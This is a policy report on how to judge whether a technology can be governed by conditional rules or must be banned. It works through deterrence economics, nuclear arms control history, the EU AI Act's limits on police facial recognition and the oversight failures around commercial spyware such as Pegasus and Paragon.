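# How to judge whether a technology can be governed by conditional rules or has to be banned

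## What it means to say conditions cannot govern a technology

Governments control most dangerous technologies by attaching conditions to them. A pharmacist may sell morphine to a patient with a prescription. A laboratory may keep anthrax if it registers and guards its stocks, and in many countries the police may tap a phone once a judge has signed a warrant. Governments have banned a few technologies outright. Treaties forbid chemical weapons, biological weapons and, for the states that have joined, anti-personnel landmines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces all three bans to the idea that some risks are intolerable in themselves and that states should prohibit them instead of trying to manage them.

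Campaigners and scholars have asked for the same treatment of other technologies, from facial recognition in public places to the most capable AI. Many give the practical reason that no conditions would make the technology safe, so only a ban will work. Whether that is true of a given technology depends on facts such as what an inspector can see and how much a cheat stands to gain, and on how well a ban would work against the same cheats.

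### From free use to prohibition

Rules for a technology lie on a scale. Four points on it matter most.

| Rule | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Leaves anyone free to use the technology | Riding a bicycle, which in most countries takes no licence |
| Conditional rule | Allows the technology only for stated purposes, users or safeguards | Driving a car, which takes a licence, insurance and a sober driver |
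| Moratorium | Bans the technology until a stated date or until a stated condition holds | A hosepipe ban that ends when the reservoirs refill |
| Categorical ban | Forbids the technology, or one use of it, whatever the purpose or safeguards | Smoking on a passenger flight |

A categorical ban has no exceptions, but it can be quite narrow. The smoking ban covers one place. Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, a 2021 open letter from more than 200 organisations and experts, calls for an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. That wording does not cover a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it.

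The scale has finer steps too. In *Debate on whether we should use gene-editing technology*, Vincent and Jane (2015) listed five: prohibit, discourage, permit, encourage and require. They objected that "ban it or allow it" is a false choice, since a government could require scientists to study a technique while forbidding everyone else to use it. That would be a conditional rule based on who the user is. One law can also cover most of the scale. The European Union's AI Act, as *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes it, lets low-risk systems onto the market freely, regulates high-risk ones and bans those it classes as an unacceptable risk.

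Terms for bans and conditional rules vary between authors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts prohibitions into absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoriums and restrictions. A "conditional ban" forbids something unless certain conditions hold, so it is what this report calls a conditional rule.

A moratorium is as binding as a ban while it lasts, but a dated moratorium lapses unless someone renews it, whereas a ban stays in force until someone repeals it. A group of scientists called in March 2019 for a moratorium on making genetically modified children. In a text carried by the Mexican university outlet UNAM Global, they proposed a fixed period with no clinical use, after which nations would commit to approve none unless certain conditions held. The plan would therefore start as a moratorium and become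 a conditional rule. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the director of the US National Institutes of Health backed the call.

Kentaro Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, argued for pauses of this kind on new digital technologies because few meet an urgent need and all are hard to withdraw. The campaigners against biometric surveillance wanted a ban instead. Amnesty International (2021), which helped draft their letter, granted that a moratorium could allow time for evidence and public debate, but objected that it stops a technology only temporarily.

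### Hard to regulate, or ungovernable by conditions

A rule is not hopeless just because people break it. George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that every society tolerates some violations because complete enforcement would cost far too much. A city could catch almost every speeding driver if it hired enough police officers, but no city pays for that many.

Economists describe the point at which a rule begins to hold with a short formula. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time and money on something else. Write *g* for what a violator gains, *p* for the chance that the authorities catch and punish the violator, and *F* for the penalty. To a first approximation, the threat of punishment deters only if

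*p* × *F* > *g*.

If a violator gains 100 by breaking a condition and the penalty is 1,000, the chance of being penalized must exceed 10% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. At exactly 10%, the violator breaks even.

Suppose that inspectors catch one violator in twenty. The expected penalty falls to 50, and cheating becomes profitable. The regulator can hire enough inspectors to more than double the detection rate, or raise the fine above 2,000. Such a technology is hard to regulate, but more money, more inspectors or higher penalties would solve the problem. Suppose instead that violations leave so little trace that inspectors catch one violator in ten thousand. The fine would then have to exceed a million, which few violators could pay.

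Penalties cannot rise without limit. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. And an agency that pursues convictions too eagerly will convict innocent people, which weakens deterrence because obeying the law no longer reliably keeps people out of trouble.

The formula also considers each violation separately, which makes some rules look more effective than they are. If each violation carries an independent 10% risk of conviction, a person who commits ten has about a 65% chance of being convicted at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a person who needs to succeed only once faces a 10% risk. Stigler concluded that thieves do best with rare attempts at very large sums. For the same reason, any rule meant to prevent a single disaster is weaker. The formula does not apply to people who do not care about punishment, and only a lack of access to the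 materials or the skill stops them.

Conditions cannot govern a technology in practice when no enforceable conditional rule would keep its harm tolerable and a ban would do better. This is a stricter standard than much of the campaign literature uses. Access Now's letter bases its case on the claim that no technical or legal safeguards "could ever fully eliminate the threat". That is probably true of facial recognition, but it is also true of cars, which no country bans. Justifying a ban also requires showing that the threat left under the best safeguards would be intolerable and that a ban would leave less of it.

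### A ban also needs enforcing

Advocates most often skip the second of those steps. A ban also has violators and needs inspectors and a budget, so the same inequality applies to it. Schwab and colleagues found 127 provisions that prohibit some use, capability or outcome of general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 name no means of detecting a breach. The conditional prohibitions more often name one, because most of them belong to administrative systems that already employ supervisors, while the absolute ones tend to sit in criminal statutes and ethics charters and depend on complaints or ordinary policing. The count covers only what legal texts specify, and police can catch offenders under a statute that doesn't mention detection, but it is still a reason not to assume that a stricter rule is safer.

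A ban can make the deterrence condition easier to meet. If nobody may own a device, finding one is enough to prove a violation, so *p* rises. Closing the legal market reduces what a manufacturer can earn, so *g* falls. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or control technologies and concluded that bans restrict research and commerce most. Researchers work in the open and need funding, and companies avoid lawsuits.

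The people who obey a ban are often those who would have kept to the conditions anyway. Sandberg gives the example of recreational drugs. Production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition, but scientific research on the drugs fell drastically, so the ban removed much of the benefit and left much of the harm.

A fair comparison is between the best attainable conditional rule and the best attainable ban. Comparing an underfunded licensing office with a hypothetical ban that everyone obeys will always favor the ban.

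### Where the claim comes from

An early argument that conditions cannot govern a technology came from arms control. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), written by a board of consultants for the US State Department, examined a treaty that would let nations develop atomic energy as they liked provided they built no bombs. The consultants agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not make such a treaty safe. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to look for bad faith inside ordinary plants, and a single uranium plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. The board worried even more about national rivalry, because each country would suspect the others and feel pressure to cheat first.

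*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency run every intrinsically dangerous operation, including uranium mining and research on explosives. Nations would keep the safer work, under licence. For national governments, this amounted to a ban on the dangerous part of the field and a conditional rule for the rest.

Governments never adopted the plan, and later events suggest the board was too pessimistic about inspection. Countries kept their own nuclear programmes, most of them under inspection, and Toyama credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 with limiting nuclear weapons to eight or nine states. Sandberg attributes the result to control over raw materials, processes and key components, and to political pressure more than to law. Nuclear technology turned out to be partly governable because bombs need rare materials and large plants.

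Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, restated the inspection problem in general terms by modelling a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. The rival must have a high enough chance of detecting cheating, but the monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement is possible. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, added that almost all technology is dual use, with both civilian and military applications, so states hesitate to give up the civilian benefits to limit weapons.

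A second line of argument concerns research itself. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. According to a news account carried by IATP, an American institute for agriculture and trade policy, he took the US decision to abandon biological weapons as his precedent and thought that verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

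They disagreed more about whether a ban could hold than about the danger. Sandberg's survey partly supports each of them. He found that bans can work where a technology needs large, costly and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail where small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives are strong, or where many parties have a stake. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

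The most recent version comes from scholars of surveillance. In 2018 the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a total ban on facial recognition in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, and the campaign that led to the 2021 letter followed. Not everyone who supports a ban bases the case on enforcement. Luke Stark argued in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019) that the technology does harm even when it is perfectly accurate, because it attaches numbers to faces and so feeds racial classification. If he is right, better inspection would not prevent the harm. His objection is to the technology itself, so evidence about enforcement can neither support nor refute it. Even so, Stark would ban facial recognition only for "almost all practical purposes" and would allow tightly regulated devices such as aids for people with impaired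 sight.

### The seven questions

People who hold that conditions cannot govern a technology usually name four features. Covert use is use that neither the people affected nor the overseer can notice. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system from its accepted purpose to others that nobody openly approved. Compliance is unverifiable when nobody can gather good enough evidence to show whether a party is keeping the rule. Marginal cost is low when one more use or copy costs little once the technology exists. Covert use and unverifiable compliance push *p* towards zero, and low marginal cost increases the number of people who could break the rule. Function creep can widen the permitted uses until little remains forbidden.

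These features count against conditional rules, but most of them count against bans too. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption through export controls, and Sandberg reports that the attempt largely failed because code is easy to move. A complete ban would have met the same difficulty. A regulator can learn from a reversible violation but may get no second chance after an irreversible one, and the usual list of features doesn't distinguish between them. It also leaves out what people lose when a useful technology disappears.

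The test therefore adds three questions, about reversibility, whether a ban would hold better and what a ban would forfeit. All seven questions apply, in order, to the strongest conditional rule that anyone could enforce. The first five assess how badly that rule would fail. Even if it would fail badly, a ban is justified only if it would hold better (question 6) and is worth what it would forfeit (question 7).

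1. Can anyone see forbidden use when it happens?
2. Can an inspector tell forbidden work from permitted work well enough to verify compliance?
3. Will permitted uses spread to purposes that nobody openly approved?
4. How many people could break the rule, and how cheaply?
5. Can anyone undo the first violation, or at least contain it?
6. Would the best attainable ban hold better than the best attainable conditional rule?
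7. What would a ban forfeit, and do the losses it prevents outweigh that?

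## State the strongest conditional rule before rejecting it

The test starts with a draft of the best conditional rule that anyone could realistically enforce, detailed enough to show who would check what. This excludes rules that would need an inspector in every room and rules that no parliament would pass. The draft matters because testing a weak rule doesn't show what a better one could do. If the only condition on a police camera is a policy that the police wrote for themselves, for example, most of the seven questions will count against it, even if a stronger rule could work.

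### What a rule can attach to

A drafter first has to decide what the rule attaches to, because that choice fixes what an overseer must be able to observe.

| The rule attaches to | Everyday example | What an overseer would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Nobody may keep an unregistered gun | The object, on a person or in a building |
| Manufacture | Only licensed firms may make fireworks | Workshops, deliveries of ingredients and output |
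| Sale | A pharmacist may sell morphine only on prescription | Transactions, usually through the seller's records |
| Use | No driver may hold a phone at the wheel | The act itself, or a trace that it leaves |
| Purpose | Officers may search a police database only for their work | Why somebody acted, inferred from documents and circumstances |
| Result | A factory may not pollute a river above a set level | The harm, and a link from the harm back to whoever caused it |

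The evidence gets harder to collect towards the bottom of the table. An inspector can find a gun that someone keeps in a drawer, but a database search is over in seconds, and nobody can observe a purpose directly. Results are often visible, but only after the harm has happened, so a rule about results works better for river pollution than for an epidemic.

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act variously cover the sale of a system, its use, and the results of its use. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that builds a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Social scoring is banned only where the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context. The ban on live facial recognition by police covers only use, so a police force may own such a system, and an inspector who finds one hasn't shown that the force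 broke the ban.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, found that several US city ordinances forbid officials from even possessing or requesting the technology. It also warned that a rule covering only purchases would miss systems that companies donate.

### Tools that strengthen a condition

Licensing gives the regulator a list of users to inspect and makes unlicensed use an offence in itself. Prior authorisation by a judge similarly helps enforce limits on purpose. An inspector cannot see why an officer searched for a face, but can check whether the officer had a warrant for that face on that day. This safeguard is weaker when the judge hears only from the applicant, as is usually the case.

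Logs make later checking possible, provided the operator cannot rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code that software calculates from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code stored in the next entry no longer matches it. If an outside body keeps a copy of the latest code, it can also detect an operator who alters an entry and recalculates the later codes to match.

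An auditor can then sample the log. Suppose an officer makes 20 improper searches, and the auditor examines a random 5% of entries and recognises any improper search among them. The auditor has about a 64% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the officer runs half of those searches on a system that keeps no log, the chance drops to about 40%.

Technical locks prevent a violation instead of recording it. For example, a lock could stop a facial recognition system from loading a list of wanted people until someone enters a valid authorisation number. Locks work well against hurried or careless staff, but less well against anyone who controls the software and can remove the lock.

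Liability and loss of the licence raise the penalty, *F* in the deterrence formula. Liability lets injured people sue, so many more people look for violations at no cost to the regulator, but they can sue only if they know what happened to them. Losing a licence can cost far more than a fine. If a conviction in the earlier example also ended a licence worth 9,000 in future profits, the total penalty would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and a detection rate just over 1% would be enough to deter the violation. The threat of losing a licence works on companies. A government won't close a police force for misusing cameras, but it can take the cameras away.

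### Article 5 and police facial recognition

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed attempts to combine these tools. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database.

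The prohibition gives way where the use is strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

- a targeted search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences in the Act's Annex II, if national law punishes that offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

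None of these exceptions applies automatically. A country must first opt in by passing a law that names the authorities, objectives and offences covered. It may set stricter rules, or never opt in. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use in advance, after finding that it is necessary, proportionate and limited in time, area and the people it covers.

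Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. Nobody may make a decision that has harmful legal effects on a person based on the system's output alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The police must report every use to two national regulators. Those regulators send annual figures to the European Commission, which publishes totals.

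An urgency clause lets the police start without authorisation in a justified emergency if they request it within 24 hours. They may also register the system afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The clause does not waive the impact assessment.

The prohibition applies only when every part of the definition is met. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a clear example of a violation, in which police put facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the prohibition does not apply if the mall's owner runs the same cameras on its own behalf to detect crime. The owner faces the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead. An overseer looking at the cameras would need to know who ordered the search to tell the two cases apart.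 Unlocking a phone with a face also falls outside the prohibition, because the phone only checks a claimed identity.

The largest omission is retrospective identification, in which police run recorded footage through the software. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argued in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that this may intrude even more, because police have more footage and more time. Yet police may seek authorisation up to 48 hours after the search without having to show urgency, and they need none to identify a potential suspect. The line between real-time and retrospective identification is also open to dispute. Biometric Update's *Police in Germany using live facial recognition* described a system in Saxony and Berlin that worked with a delay of a few seconds. The Act counts anything "without significant delay" as real time, so a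 short artificial pause should not get around the ban, but the Act doesn't set an exact time limit.

### A ban that works as a conditional rule

In July, a Commission spokesperson called the provision "a clear prohibition" (Eunews, 2026). That is accurate for police use in countries that have not opted in. In countries that have, Article 5 is a conditional rule because it allows specified users to use the technology for specified purposes, with specified safeguards. The scraping ban a few lines earlier has no exceptions anywhere in the Union.

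A conditional rule can also have the same effect as a ban, so it is better to classify a rule by what it lets people do than by its title. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a British civil liberties group's response to a government consultation, supports banning emotion recognition in principle. As an alternative, it suggests a regulator that refuses any tool without adequate scientific validity. If Liberty is right that emotion recognition cannot meet that standard, the condition would keep it out as effectively as a ban.

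Italy shows one way a country can opt in. Under a draft decree its government approved on 4 August 2026, described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, a public prosecutor authorises each use for up to 15 days, renewable for another 15, and must specify the area and the people sought. Police must delete anything they collect without authorisation, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The draft does not list those other bases. The country's data protection authority had warned in July that such an open exception would substantially weaken the safeguards. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reports that Italy had switched on real-time recognition by 1 October.

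The July 2026 amendments left the police provision in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, records that they rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibitions, one on non-consensual AI-made intimate images and one on child abuse material. They also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including the weaker conditions on retrospective identification, by 16 months.

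The best-documented actions against police systems have come from data protection authorities. Czech police shut down live facial recognition at Prague airport, in use since 2018, after the national authority confirmed that it broke data protection law, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia turns off Prague airport facial recognition system amid legal violations*. In Rome, the Interior Ministry suspended facial recognition at the Olympic Stadium a day after the Italian authority demanded it, according to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia. Austria's authority ruled against a retrospective search in which police compared a photo from a protest with more than 600,000 faces, which led them to investigate an innocent person, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the group that brought the complaint. These cases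 suggest that police obey an overseer with the power to stop them. They are weaker evidence that an overseer can detect violations, because each case concerns a use that was already known.

### Two judgments of the same law

Liberty takes Article 5 as its model. It wants a baseline ban on live recognition, a short statutory list of permitted purposes, and independent authorisation. It would add 14 days' public notice of each deployment, except in urgent cases, as well as a central public register and a well-funded oversight body. The same framework would cover retrospective searches.

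In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch, which monitors state surveillance, warned against copying the Act. It called the safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable" and held that no legal framework could ever be adequate. Giannini and Tas give this some support. They note that the offences in Annex II have no common European definition, so the same search could be lawful in one country and forbidden in another. They also ask whom the police are "specifically" targeting when they know of a bomb threat but have no suspect. Police also register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

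Those are faults of drafting, and a legislature could correct most of them. Statewatch's deeper objection is that live recognition checks the identity of everyone who walks past, so even a lawful deployment treats a crowd as suspects. Better enforcement would not change that, but Statewatch still listed what it would want if governments went ahead: an independent body that approves or refuses each request and investigates breaches, and published statistics. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that a coalition of digital rights groups drew up its own "minimum, necessary" protections in June 2026. Such lists are useful for writing the strongest conditional rule, because a technology's critics have little reason to make the conditions too weak.

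Combining these pieces gives a stronger rule than Article 5. It would keep the Act's list of purposes and require the same authorisation for retrospective searches. A judge with no part in the investigation would decide whether to authorise each search. The software would not run without an authorisation number and would write to a tamper-evident log, with the data protection authority holding the codes. Police would have to delete all unauthorised data, and the oversight body could suspend a force's access. None of this needs new technology. An officer could still evade the rule by running a photograph through a commercial app on a personal phone. The seven questions should cover weaknesses like this, which better drafting alone will not remove.

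### Unfair comparisons

According to ARTICLE 19, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban several forms of public biometric surveillance, but the final negotiations weakened the text. Comparing the Parliament's version with Italy's decree therefore means comparing an ideal ban with a real conditional rule. The ban that European governments were willing to pass was Article 5, which includes exceptions. Bans can also be reversed, as some US cities have done.

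Defenders of conditional rules can make the opposite mistake. They assume safeguards will work as written, with every judge studying every application, but then point out that people evade actual bans, such as the one on drugs.

It is also a mistake to treat missing regulation as proof that regulation is impossible. Statewatch described facial recognition as largely unregulated in Britain and concluded that its live use could not be regulated effectively. The lack of rules doesn't support that conclusion, because rules that don't exist yet can't have failed. The British government has since announced a statute and a watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

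In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, the legal scholar Daniel Gervais (2010) argued that technologies still far from fully developed tend to defeat regulation, because they evolve in directions that neither lawmakers nor markets control. The less developed the technology, the greater the risk that a rule fails to work as intended. This argument also counts against bans, which intervene in the same unpredictable development and may cut off more of the benefits. Gervais concluded that governments should regulate such technologies differently and "probably less". Better evidence that conditional rules cannot work would be a regulator that had money, legal powers and a well-drafted rule and still failed, or a specific reason why no inspector could ever observe the violation.

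## Can forbidden use be seen? Commercial spyware

Regulators enforce most rules about use with help from the people those rules protect. A diner who falls ill reports the restaurant, and a tenant complains about a landlord who turns off the heating. Covert use removes that help, because people who don't know that an agency read their messages or that police ran live facial recognition on them have no reason to complain. The overseer then knows only what the agency or police force reports, and officials rarely report their own violations.

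Covertness therefore lowers *p* in the deterrence condition, the chance that a violation is punished. If *p* is 2%, deterring a violation that gains 100 requires a penalty above 5,000 (100 ÷ 0.02), five times the penalty required if *p* is 10%.

Several things must happen before a violator is punished, and each added requirement lowers the chance of punishment. Suppose that one target in five finds out, that half of those can show who was responsible, and that the authorities punish one in five of the culprits identified. The chance of punishment, *p*, is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. If every target found out and nothing else changed, *p* would rise to 10%. Exposure helps a great deal, but a government that can block an investigation keeps *p* low even after the spying becomes public.

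An agency that spies on a hundred people may not be much more likely to be caught than one that spies on a single election rival. The risks aren't fully independent, because a government that can declare one file secret can do the same to all hundred.

### Warrants, contracts and export licences

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell, mainly to governments, for secretly reading and controlling someone's phone. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. The European Parliament counted 22 end users of NSO's products in at least 14 EU countries.

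The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Preliminary Remarks on Modern Spyware* (2022) reports that an operator of the spyware Pegasus can read encrypted messages, download photos, track the phone's location and switch on its camera and microphone. Researchers suspect that recent versions stay only in temporary memory, so nearly all trace vanishes when the phone is turned off. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry into spyware concluded in its *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023) that targets can hardly ever detect an intrusion. Even when they do, proving who was responsible is very difficult.

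Spyware vendors sell concealment as a feature. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* quotes a document that Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded rival of NSO, gave to the US immigration agency ICE. Paragon promised a team that would help the agency while "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution".

Governments and vendors rely on warrants, sales contracts and export licences to keep spyware within limits. In Poland, surveillance normally needs a judge's approval, but the European Parliament's inquiry found that judges saw only what the applicant chose to submit. This was often a summary, which sometimes omitted the target's name, the suspected crime or the method. One Warsaw court received several dozen applications a day. According to testimony, the agencies knew which judge was on call outside office hours and could time a request to reach a friendly one. The inquiry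 could not establish whether a judge had authorised any of the known Pegasus attacks in Poland.

One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign when Poland's anti-corruption bureau had his phone infected. In *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), Brejza says that the operators obtained 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of them. It is hard to imagine a fine large enough to outweigh the benefit of winning an election.

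A vendor can enforce its contract only if it finds out about misuse. NSO told the inquiry that it investigates only after whistleblowers or the media raise a case. When Pegasus was used against nine US State Department employees, the company said it had no indication of this and would investigate because Reuters had asked (Schneier, *NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials*). Paragon "has no technical way to know if customers misuse its software", according to a Wired article quoted in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026). After reports of misuse in Italy, Paragon cancelled its two contracts with the country's intelligence services instead of investigating.

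An overseer could at least use export licences to find out who owns the software, but the licensing countries, chiefly Israel, gave the inquiry no information about customers. Inside the EU, Cyprus became an export hub, and Parliament asked it to repeal licences that did not comply with EU law.

### How abuse came to light

The first large exposure began with a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus customers may have targeted. A group of journalists and researchers obtained it and published their findings in July 2021 as the Pegasus Project. They identified successful or attempted hacks of 37 phones belonging to activists, journalists, dissidents and business executives, according to Malwarebytes' *Ban Pegasus spyware, urges European Union Data Protection Supervisor* (2022).

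Messaging and phone companies have since become an important source of evidence. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that attackers had used Paragon's spyware, Graphite, against about 90 of its users (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). Italian journalists and activists learned from WhatsApp's notice that they were among those targeted, and the Italian authorities then opened an investigation. ARTICLE 19 argued in its *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case* (2025) that the true number of victims was probably higher.

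Outside researchers, most prominently Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, confirm many of these cases by examining phones. For *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), Citizen Lab also mapped servers it believes Paragon and its customers use, which gave it evidence that didn't depend on a target handing over a phone. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), it found with high confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. Apple warned a Serbian prosecutor who had investigated official corruption.

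No judge, vendor or licensing office reported the misuse in any of these cases. This is fairly strong evidence that the official conditions do little to detect misuse, though an abuse that a judge quietly prevented would not have become a scandal.

The counts can't show what share of abuse comes to light. Dividing 37 by 50,000 wouldn't give that share, because the list includes phone numbers that may never have been attacked, and researchers can examine only the phones they receive. The counts also can't show how many officials held back for fear of exposure, but they do show that five years of scandals have not deterred everyone. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reports that one victim was a member of the PEGA committee who was hacked with Pegasus while investigating the spyware.

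Exposing spyware use often doesn't establish who ordered the surveillance or whether it was lawful. In 47 Spanish cases, nobody outside the government knows who authorised the spyware. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee found the surveillance of several activists lawful, which the activists dispute. Hungary's data protection authority fully cleared the government's use of Pegasus, according to IAPP's *EDPS calls for Pegasus ban, Hungary DPA finds no fault*. Outsiders can't tell whether the Hungarian agencies obeyed the law or the authority saw only what the agencies showed it.

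### Ban it or set strict conditions

In February 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded that banning the development and deployment of spyware as powerful as Pegasus in the EU would be "the most effective option". One of its reasons was that the technology makes control over its use very difficult. Its other reasons would hold even if every use were visible. Full access to a phone exposes so much that it takes away the essence of the right to privacy. Spyware also relies on unfixed security flaws, so permitting it, even under strict conditions, leaves all phone users at risk.

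The EDPS stopped short of a categorical ban. It accepted that an operator might lawfully use some spyware features, with others switched off, against a very serious danger such as an imminent terrorist attack. It listed safeguards for such cases, including judges who know what kind of surveillance they are approving and limits on using the results as evidence in court.

In June 2023 the European Parliament recommended conditions for the use of spyware, by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions. "Instead of banning spyware," the committee's chair, Jeroen Lenaers, said in Parliament's *Spyware*, the EU should make sure that member states meet requirements such as effective judicial authorisation and independent oversight. Police would need a specific purpose and a time limit. The authorities would have to notify targets and anyone else whose data they had accessed. Parliament also wanted an independent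 EU Tech Lab that could examine phones. In its *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission*, it added that an independent body with security clearance must be able to audit every purchase.

Countries would have to investigate past abuse and bring their laws up to standard before using spyware. *PEGA Committee does not go all the way on spyware regulation*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, called this a "condition-based moratorium". EDRi had wanted a ban, and its *Spyware and state abuse* called for one covering both the software and its commercial market. A report for PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, took a position close to Parliament's, asking states to refrain from using such spyware until experts had found their surveillance laws compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

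Parliament's plan addresses the right weaknesses. Notice and phone examinations would help targets find out they had been spied on, and audited purchases would help show who was responsible. But the recommendation was not binding, and the member states whose agencies use spyware would have had to carry out much of it. EPRS (2024), Parliament's research service, wrote that other institutions had avoided meaningful action. Rijtano reported that the recommendations were still unimplemented as of November 2026. Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted the inquiry's report, said that governments had learned there would be no consequences.

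Nobody has tried the plan's strict conditions, so they have not failed. But the governments' refusal raises doubt about whether the strongest realistically enforceable rule could include them. It counts equally against the EDPS's ban, which would need the same governments' consent.

### Sanctions, courts and the Pall Mall Process

The United States put pressure on vendors. Grey Dynamics' *Paragon Spyware* explains that the Commerce Department placed NSO on its Entity List in 2021, which meant the company needed government approval to trade with US firms. An executive order quoted by Access Now also bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government.

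The Biden White House froze ICE's $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024 to check whether it complied with the order. According to 404 Media, which is still suing for the records, ICE revived the contract in August 2025 and closed it in January 2026. By then, ICE had released 77 of the 673 pages that might be relevant, and most of those 77 were heavily redacted.

Courts have begun to penalise vendors too. In May 2025 a US jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages for attacks on its users. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company behind the spyware Predator. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. It took the journalist Thanasis Koukakis almost five years to obtain the conviction. The court suspended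 the sentences pending appeal, and the people who ordered the surveillance remain unidentified. These cases raise the risk far more for companies that sell spyware than for officials who use it.

The newest international effort is the Pall Mall Process, led by Britain and France. Fourteen governments adopted its first guidelines for the industry on 11 November 2026, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin 2026). Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor misuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties. Martin reports that any pressure to comply should come from the governments that license exports of the tools and also buy them, so companies would be policed by their own customers. The United States backed the guidelines,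 but human rights groups said they fell short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks 2026).

### Wiretaps are covert too

A defender of conditional rules can point out that people never notice wiretaps either, yet many countries govern them with warrants. If secrecy alone made a rule fail, wiretap law should have failed too. Whether the comparison holds depends on what else wiretap law relies on.

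Police traditionally need the telephone company to connect a wiretap. The European Parliament's inquiry noted that large Polish operators keep a dedicated team to answer such requests. The team usually knows little about the content or the case, but it can record which number an agency tapped and when. An auditor who compares those records with the court's warrants can find a tap that no judge approved. Spyware reaches the phone without a request to the operator, so the operator has no records to compare with the warrants.

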